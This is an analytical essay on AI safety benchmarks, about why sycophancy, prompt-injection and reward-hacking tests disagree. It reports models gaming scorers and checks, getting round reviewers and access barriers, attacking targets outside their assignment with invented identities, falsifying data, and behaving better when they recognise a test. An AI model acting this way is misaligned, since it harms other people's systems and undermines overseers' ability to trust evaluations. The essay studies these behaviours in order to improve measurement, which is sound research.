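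Neither figure is a count of propensity tests. Of the 50 benchmarks, 42 percent concern factual claims about the world, and a model that gets a fact wrong may lack the knowledge. Shi and colleagues recommend that designers separate honesty from capability, as the MASK benchmark already does.

The largest of the three collections, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks. These include tests of refusal, attacks, bias, toxicity and medical safety, and the catalogue does not mark which ones measure a propensity.

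### Rapid growth, or a peak in 2023

Tests for agents have multiplied. Li and colleagues found two from 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025. All six tests of agents' own tendencies date from 2025 or 2026. That is fast growth from nothing, but researchers were posting thousands of new capability benchmarks in the same period.

Solanke's catalogue, by contrast, peaks in 2023, with 57 benchmarks, about four times as many as in 2022. The number fell by 18 percent in 2024, to about 47, and more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that researchers are moving from producing benchmarks to refining them. If the catalogue is complete, the decline counts against the prediction, because the rewards for publishing a benchmark did not disappear after 2023.

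There are good reasons to doubt that Solanke's catalogue is complete. It has fewer than 39 benchmarks for 2025 across all areas of AI safety, down more than 18 percent from 47. Li and colleagues found 22 from that year for agents alone, going by the dates in their citations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, more than the catalogue contains. Solanke was also still adding entries. An audit in November 2025 covered 176 benchmarks, and the February 2026 version has 195. Catalogues built up over time tend to miss recent papers because people have had less time to notice them.

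Wang's automated search, which is less likely to have this problem, found growth every year through 2025. But it covers tests of every kind, so safety benchmarks could have declined while the total grew. Some older types, such as tests for toxic language, may really have passed their peak. The catalogue's decline most likely comes mainly from its coverage, though nobody has repeated the count with a systematic search for safety tests.

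### Claims to be first, and later use

Nobody has counted how often propensity tests are presented as the first of their kind. Li and colleagues describe two of the six this way: RepliBench as the first benchmark "dedicated to" measuring whether agents can copy themselves, and SHADE-Arena as the first "highly diverse" dataset of its kind for sabotage and monitoring. Both claims may be true, though each is narrowly worded. Li and colleagues also call their own survey the first systematic analysis of its subject, so such claims are not limited to benchmarks.

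The evidence on later use is stronger, though it covers safety benchmarks in general. Solanke put only 7 of the 195 benchmarks in the "Popular" tier, for those that have become a community standard or collected many citations. The code repositories of 137 benchmarks are stale, as are 96 of the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models.

Both figures may overstate how common neglect is. A benchmark from early 2026 has had no time to collect citations, and a repository can go unchanged because the work is finished. A lack of peer review does not always mean a test is neglected, either. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue but has more than 2,600 citations.

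Some propensity tests have users outside the team that built them. In 2026, at least three groups ran or rebuilt existing tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They did so partly to criticise the tests, but this is still reuse, which the prediction gives no reason to expect.

Two benchmarks' scores may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Solanke found that a "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model keeps forbidden information secret, an average over several aspects of a student's personal safety, or a weighted rating of medical answers. A high refusal rate is good on a test of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless ones. Solanke gives examples of these mismatches but has not counted them across the whole catalogue.

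### Four safety tests, four rankings

To see whether the choice of benchmark affects which models look safe, Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails, a technique called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench applies pressure to meet a target. Five of the twelve models show the range of results, with the percentages giving the share of unsafe outcomes:

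| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

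Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, a measure of how similar several rankings are. If m tests each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums, then, leaving ties aside,

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

Suppose two tests rank three models. If both give the same order, the models' rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If they give opposite orders, every sum is 4 and W is 0. For unrelated rankings from m tests, W averages 1/m, which is 0.25 for four tests. The average is above 0 because some models will do well on several tests by luck.

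W for the four rankings was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so unrelated rankings would give a W at least this high about 94 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of agreement.

The calculation rests on less data than "twelve models and four tests" suggests. It leaves out Llama 4 Maverick, which has no AgentHarm score. Of the other 11 models, ten scored zero on InjecAgent and the eleventh failed once in 50 attempts, so InjecAgent hardly ranks them. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4 and 20 percent on only 50 requests, so much of their order could be luck. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 instead of 0.10. Without InjecAgent, W is also about 0.19, below the 0.33 that three unrelated rankings would average. Neither recalculation changes the conclusion.

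These rankings can disagree even if all the tests are good. A model can refuse a criminal's request and still obey an instruction hidden in an email, because the two situations call for different skills. Li and colleagues likewise describe the tests as measuring separate dimensions of safety. AgentDojo's results are also internally consistent. Its tasks take place in several simulated settings, including banking and travel, and the rankings from the four settings that most models completed had rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.92.

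The two prompt-injection tests are harder to reconcile because they cover the same risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. This may be partly because InjecAgent dates from 2024 and developers have since trained their models to resist similar attacks. The comparison used the harder of InjecAgent's two versions because most models had scored close to zero on the basic one.

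We can learn much less about propensity tests from the comparison than its headline number suggests, because only ODCV-Bench comes close to being one. The study therefore cannot show whether two tests of the same propensity agree. Such tests may well disagree, since small changes to a single test can greatly alter its result. Li and colleagues report that in a study of scheming, removing one tool from the agent's set cut the scheming rate from 59 to 3 percent. Two teams that made different choices about that tool would have reported very different rates of scheming.

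### What sycophancy tests count

Sycophancy is the best place to look for agreement, because many teams have tried to measure it. Recent papers name at least a dozen sycophancy benchmarks, including two unrelated ones called Syco-bench and SycoBench-600. Four of the best known measure different things. The descriptions below come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), except the one of Syco-bench, which comes from *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025).

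| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Disputes the answer to a maths or medical question | The answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right |
| SYCON Bench | Keeps objecting for five rounds | The model abandons its position |
| ELEPHANT | Asks for advice or describes a personal conflict | The reply affirms the user's feelings, hedges, or accepts the user's assumptions |
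| Syco-bench | Varies across four separate tests | Taking the user's side, mirroring the user's views, favouring the user's ideas, or accepting delusions |

Suppose a model correctly reads a chart as showing a 40 percent rise, and a tired user insists that sales doubled. The model replies that it must have been a hard quarter, but that the rise was 40 percent. SycEval and SYCON Bench would record no sycophancy because the answer stayed the same, while ELEPHANT would probably flag the sympathy. Now suppose the model misreads the chart and corrects itself when the user points out the mistake. SycEval would count the correction towards its overall sycophancy rate and SYCON Bench would count it as a "flip", though most people would call the reply honest.

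According to Celebi and colleagues, the correlations among Syco-bench's four parts are below 0.3. At 0.3, one score accounts for 9 percent of the variation in another. Capability tests in the study of 591 models had an average correlation of 0.73, so a model's score on one capability test usually predicts its scores on others far better than its score on one part of Syco-bench predicts its scores on the other parts.

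*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests more directly by running them on the same models at several stages of training. The tests are SycEval, ELEPHANT, and an older one by Perez and colleagues that records how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinion. The table shows how the scores changed when the developers trained the raw models on examples of instructions and good replies.

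| Model | SycEval | Opinion test | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 71.4% → 91.8% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 72.1% → 84.8% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

On SycEval alone, this training appears to make models less sycophantic, but on the other two tests it appears to make all three models more sycophantic. Raw models are difficult to test because they often continue a text instead of answering it, and Yang and colleagues had to discard incoherent replies. A raw model may also give up a correct answer out of confusion rather than a tendency to please, which would still raise its SycEval score.

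The tests agreed more later in training. The finished version of OLMo 3 had the highest score on SycEval and ELEPHANT and tied for the highest on the opinion test. All three tests supported the paper's main conclusion that most sycophancy is present before developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. Tests that define sycophancy differently can therefore support the same conclusion, but three models are too few to show whether the tests generally rank models alike.

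Scores from different tests are not comparable, even when they are all percentages. PARROT uses multiple-choice questions and adds a claim by a supposed expert that a wrong option is correct. GPT-5 followed the expert 4 percent of the time. On FIGS, which uses ten-turn conversations, the later GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. These two scores don't show that OpenAI's models became more sycophantic, because the pressure, the questions and the scoring all changed along with the model.

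### Justified corrections and unstable scores

Pulipaka and colleagues examined what existing tests flag. They put 400 of SycEval's questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and challenged each answer with the test's strongest objection, which includes an invented citation. GPT-4o, the grader in the original test, flagged 93 cases of sycophancy. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, it flagged 40, only 29 of which GPT-4o had also flagged.

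The researchers then read the 20 of Gemini's 40 flags that their own LLM judge had rejected. In nine, the model had replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In the other 11, it had kept a correct answer but worded it differently from the official one, and the grader had marked it wrong. In the remaining 20 flags, the model had given up a correct answer, so the test does detect real sycophancy. The problem is SycEval's overall rate, which combines changes towards and away from the correct answer. SycEval also reports the two separately, so readers can leave the corrections out.

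SYCON Bench had a similar problem with corrections. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user eventually gives good evidence and the model should respond to it. The scoring recorded a flip in 25 of them, including 14 that Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge passed. This was a hard test of SYCON Bench, which was not designed for such conversations.

For ELEPHANT, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies. One reply in each pair reached a justified conclusion, and the other just praised and agreed with the user. ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation flagged all 50 of the justified replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its measure of whether a reply accepts the user's assumptions did much better, flagging 10 percent of the justified replies and 88 percent of the flattering ones. But in a second experiment with six styles of reply, that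 measure flagged at least 70 percent of replies in every style, including five meant to reach the correct conclusion.

Pulipaka and colleagues have a rival benchmark to promote, and they used its judge as the standard in most of these comparisons, though they say its scores are not the ground truth. The selection of questions also raises failure rates on FIGS, as it does on Humanity's Last Exam. The designers wrote two versions of every scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. The difference between 93 and 40 flags does not depend on FIGS, since only the grader changed.

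The wording of a test can matter as much as the grader. SycEval reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model has answered than when the user objects afterwards. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that in the weaker versions, the early objection also named an answer ("I think the answer is B"), while the late one only said that the model was wrong. They added a late objection that named an answer, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer. The table gives changes, in percentage points, in how often the model adopted the user's answer.

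| Model and type of question | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, written answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

With the wording matched, models gave in less often to early objections in three of the five cases, the opposite of what SycEval had reported. The models here are small, and SycEval tested larger commercial ones, so the result does not show how much of the original difference came from the wording.

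Gupta and colleagues also moved the answer-formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in rose by 19.0 points, while Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 7.8 points. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two versions, which may explain part of the change. In a later experiment with written answers and identical wording, the move lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no difference for Qwen3-4B. The placement of an instruction included only to make marking easier can therefore change the gap between two models.

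### A scale built from people's judgements

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, took a different approach and asked people what they perceive as sycophantic. The researchers, most of them psychologists, started with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research. Across three studies, 877 participants each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how well statements described the chatbot. The researchers kept eight, which fall into three groups:

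- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

The three groups were related but distinct, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62. Chatbots instructed to flatter and agree scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. Language models acting as raters could also tell the two kinds of chatbot apart.

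This work provides evidence about which behaviours people see as belonging together, which the other tests mostly lack. For instance, none of the final eight statements concerns hedging, which ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy. But the scale has weaknesses. Telling a chatbot instructed to flatter from one instructed to argue is much easier than ranking ordinary chatbots. Each study used only 16 conversations. Because the raters judge how a chatbot comes across, not whether it is right, the scale can't distinguish agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one.

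Results from the scale also point to a disagreement about what sycophancy is. Participants who saw more sycophancy in a chatbot also tended to see more empathy, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that the warmth people want may be part of what makes a chatbot sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues insist on scoring the two separately. When they instructed eight models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users said about their feelings. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 64.4 to 7.4 percent on the sycophancy scenarios and worsened from 5.5 to 41.8 percent on the others. More data on sycophancy cannot settle whether this made it a better chatbot, because that depends on a judgement about what users need.

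### Other explanations for the disagreement

The most charitable explanation is that the field is young. The tests of agents' own tendencies are at most two years old, and researchers may still settle on a few good ones. If so, we would expect them to increasingly repair and reuse old tests instead of writing new ones. The five sycophancy papers described here are divided on this, and are far too few to reveal a trend. Gupta and colleagues repaired an existing test and published a checklist for other designers, and Yang and colleagues reused three existing tests. In the other three papers, Celebi, Pulipaka, Rehani and their respective colleagues each pointed out gaps in earlier work and introduced a new instrument.

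Sycophancy may also be several behaviours that share a name. Changing a correct answer about medicine is different from praising a bad business plan, and there is no reason why the same models should do both. This would explain the weak correlations in Syco-bench and the opposite trends that Yang and colleagues found, and the remedy would be more specific names rather than fewer tests. But differences between behaviours cannot explain why a different grader finds fewer than half as many cases in the same answers, or why moving a formatting instruction changes the result. Those are measurement faults that a new test can easily repeat.

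New tests may also be necessary because existing ones leave gaps. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks are only in English. Li and colleagues found that none of the 40 agent benchmarks was designed mainly to check whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. Only nine of the 50 deception benchmarks test whether a model leaves out something important, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Only eight cover deception aimed at evaluators, although a model that deceives evaluators could make every other test unreliable.

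These gaps justify new benchmarks, but they also show that researchers have not mainly been filling gaps. All 50 deception benchmarks test for fabricated statements. Shi and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to test because the designer must first decide what the model should have said, whereas a false statement can often be checked against a known answer. Designers who want a quick publication would therefore test for fabrication, but so would designers who worry most about invented facts, which already cause harm, for instance when lawyers submit non-existent cases to courts. The distribution of tests does not show which motive mattered more.

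Li and colleagues would prefer researchers to stop adding benchmarks and agree on a shared set of eight to ten that covers all the main risks and that everyone runs on the same models. The set would be most informative about propensities if it included at least two independent tests of the same behaviour. Researchers could then see whether a model that schemes or flatters on one test also does so on another, which the comparison of four agent benchmarks could not show.

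## What happens when good behaviour becomes a ranking

In September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a news site that covers AI. An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. Companies have claimed records for intelligence for years, but this claim also ranks models by how they tend to behave. To check that ranking, a reader would need scores for OpenAI's and rival companies' models on the same test of behaviour.

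Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The public website has 17 benchmarks, one of which ranks 20 models by how often they cheat.

### How Gray Swan counts cheating

The benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gives each model ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

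The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
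| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This arrangement avoids several faults of older leaderboards. One outside team runs the same tasks on every company's models and keeps the questions private. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, so a company cannot hide its weaker attempts the way companies could on Chatbot Arena.

The ranking is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these, but poor evidence about models with similar scores. In a scenario with five runs, a single act of cheating adds 0.8 points (a fifth of 1/25) to the overall score. That equals GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score and exceeds its lead over GPT-6.2 Sol.

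Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is the usual 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. If Gemini 4 Neon's score is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. The two scores differ by 3.9 points, or 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using that model for one kind of task. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can check for these differences.

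A low cheating rate also does not mean that a model behaves well in other ways. Google's models lead on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and against Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But the Gemini 4 models' cheating rates range from 8.0 to 19.5 percent.

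An AI agent's teammates may affect whether it cheats as much as its underlying model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94 percent when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with no record to copy, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A business that runs agents in teams cannot assume that a low cheating rate measured in agents working alone will hold.

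Several other teams measured cheating in 2026, each in its own way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable shortcuts in an existing benchmark, because human inspectors and LLM judges can both miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts as cheating any action that breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope. It uses an LLM to find these actions and treats the rates as lower bounds because the LLM may overlook some. As with sycophancy tests, the three teams' rates are not comparable.

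### What companies claim in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic call their model cards system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a number of OpenAI's own tests, including these:

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
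| Attacks a decoy outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The last row shows results without OpenAI's usual instructions about when to ask the user for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0 and 3.0 percent, so the newer model's advantage was much smaller under the conditions users normally get.

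These results support the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol in the tested situations. They include only OpenAI's models, so they cannot show that Astra is the best in the world.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how the models would behave in real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had both models redo the last step of each conversation, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. An LLM monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. If the flags are independent, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

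This comparison comes closer than invented scenarios to the average a company needs, because its mix of situations comes from actual use. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that outside users may differ. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

Anthropic makes similar comparisons, reporting that Claude Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models but slightly worse than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. A company interested only in setting records would have had reason to leave out the second comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes the more modest claim that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited recent incidents in raising its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic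 harm, from "very low" to "low".

Both companies do report results on one outside test, Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on it. OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded against Astra in 8.5 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27.0 percent for Sol. This is the closest these cards come to a common record of behaviour, but it measures only resistance to attack. Gray Swan builds the test from successive public competitions, so readers comparing two scores need to check that both come from the same version.

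### When two tests of one behaviour disagree

OpenAI's decoy test and an AISI test both measure whether a model attacks targets outside its assignment during a difficult hacking exercise. Astra and Sol rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

In OpenAI's test, the agent had to break into a particular program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI hid a second copy of the code in the equipment around the exercise, where the agent was not allowed to go. Sol attacked this decoy in more than half of its runs, and Astra never did.

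*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's simulated exercises, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code to open-source projects, and it did such things more often than Sol. OpenAI's card includes AISI's main findings. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

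Both results may be accurate, because Astra may stay within a boundary it can recognise but overstep one that nobody has stated. A company would report a perfect score if it published only the decoy test, and a 12 percent attack rate if it published only the ambiguous version of AISI's test.

AISI ran its exercises with Petri, an open-source automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and makes up any tool responses. The model under test acts as if the situation were real, and a third model scores the transcript. The researcher can change the scenario and run it again without building a new simulated office or computer network.

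Such tools help researchers respond to events. AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents in which models had attacked real software projects, and had results before Astra's release. By the time an academic benchmark on the same subject had passed peer review, companies might have replaced the model.

Automated auditing removes much of the need to build a separate benchmark for every scenario, but it does not make scores comparable. The auditor can take a conversation in a different direction each time, and changing the auditor or the judge may change the score. Two laboratories can both report "Petri results" from different scenarios, auditors and judges. If they standardise all three to make their results comparable, they have made a benchmark that developers can train on like any other. Researchers would get the most from the tool by keeping a small fixed set of scenarios to compare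 models and inventing new ones to look for unknown problems.

### Safetywashing

A behaviour score may also rise because models are getting more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They first gathered many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and reduced them to one number per model, the combination that explains most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the ranking by that number matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, this rank correlation is

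ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If five models rank in the same order on capability and on a safety benchmark, except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.9. A safety benchmark that correlates this closely with capability would show progress even if developers did nothing about safety and only built more capable models. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting that kind of improvement as progress in safety.

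The paper reports correlations of about 0.8 between capability and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. Other tests, including some of bias, had much weaker correlations with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, more capable models did worse because they knew more. The paper recommends favouring safety benchmarks whose scores are not already explained by capability.

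There are three objections to judging a benchmark by its correlation with capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. The companies with the most capable models may also put the most effort into training them to behave well, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on behaviour. And a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

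These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and agents may follow a different pattern. More capable agents could cheat less because they find honest solutions more easily, or cheat more because they find more loopholes. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5 (4.1 against 14.1 percent), perhaps because it is more capable or was better trained against cheating. Someone could repeat the calculation with the tracker's 20 models, but with so few, unrelated rankings would give a correlation above 0.45 or below −0.45 about one time in 20.

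### Better scores without better behaviour

A developer can lower a model's cheating rate by training it on scenarios like those in the test. Suppose a model always deletes other teams' files in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. Training it never to delete anything from shared storage would lower its cheating rate by four percentage points, but might leave it just as likely to cheat elsewhere. Keeping the questions private makes this harder to do on purpose. But Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, who could learn from them which kinds of shortcut Gray Swan tests for.

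OpenAI took precautions against the same problem in its own tests. It built the tests involving the automatic reviewer and the access barriers only after it had finished training Astra. It did not train the model on decoys, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. As OpenAI argues, the improvement on these tests is therefore some evidence that better behaviour carried over to new situations. OpenAI adds that finding no failures on a test does not prove that Astra will respect every restriction.

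The choice of questions can favour a new model even if nobody trains on them. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, and in one of these tests it used attacks written to defeat its earlier models. This gave the new model an advantage, as the selection of questions did on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowered the earlier models' scores, and it also ran tests with different attackers.

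Behaviour tests saturate too. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and Astra now scores 99.99 percent on a test of whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. When a company replaces such a test with one built from current failures, it also decides which difficulties the new test will cover.

Unlike a test of arithmetic, a propensity test can give misleading results because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If a model recognises half of its test runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 10 percent of the rest, its measured cheating rate would be 5 percent, half its rate in situations it takes to be real.

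Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's written reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated, and because the testing period was short, Apollo does not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

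Mentioning a test does not prove that the model changed its behaviour because of it. Suspecting a test could even make a model behave worse. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets because it thought no one would be harmed. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the results. If this belief was the main cause of the attacks, the simulations exaggerate the danger in real settings, at least as long as the model can tell real settings from simulated ones.

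### The case for ranking behaviour

According to InternetUA, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. Most public data on models' safety comes from the companies that make them. A shared ranking lets customers compare agents from Google and xAI, which they can't do using system cards that describe different tests.

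Companies can also usefully compete to reduce cheating because, unlike with caution or warmth, there is no obvious point at which reducing it further does harm. A company has little use for an agent that passes its checks by disabling them. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small offences are a warning of misbehaviour in more serious settings. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the website Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

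The value of such a race depends on who checks the results. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but its customers include the developers it ranks, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are reasons for other groups to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the results are biased. Other groups can repeat the tests only in part while the questions remain private.

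A public test can also set a minimum standard instead of rewarding the best score. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models by the cost to an attacker of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI published the ranking with a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. A similar standard for cheating would put pressure on the developer of a model with a 50 percent cheating rate without encouraging companies to compete over the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent.

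### How strong the pressure is

The pressure to report good behaviour has grown, but it still seems weaker than the pressure to report high capability. Baack and colleagues found no tests for bias, harm or resistance to attack in the 2025 release announcements. A year later, OpenAI put "aligned" next to "intelligent" in its main claim for Astra and published its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of release. OpenAI could support the capability claim with a score on OSWorld 2.0, a public benchmark of computer use, where Astra reached 72.6 percent and took about half as long per task as Sol. But it supported the alignment claim mainly with comparisons to its own models on its own tests.

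The rewards also go to different people. For decades, a university team could publish a paper by setting a capability record with a new method. A team that cannot train a leading model has little chance of making one that cheats less than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a record low cheating rate mostly benefits a large company. The team can still publish another test of cheating, so academics in this area have more incentive to create benchmarks than to set records.

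Companies can expect some commercial return from good behaviour, since a business is more likely to give file access to an agent it trusts. But a buyer can see within a day that an agent works faster, and may never notice that it cheats less.

Companies' disclosures also suggest that they do not yet treat behaviour purely as a contest. OpenAI's safety overview lists among its most important points that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and its system card describes the malicious acts that AISI observed. Companies seldom give a competitor's better capability score such prominence. OpenAI may have disclosed these findings out of a sense of duty, because of pressure from governments or because it knew outside testers would publish the results anyway, and the documents cannot show which reason mattered most.
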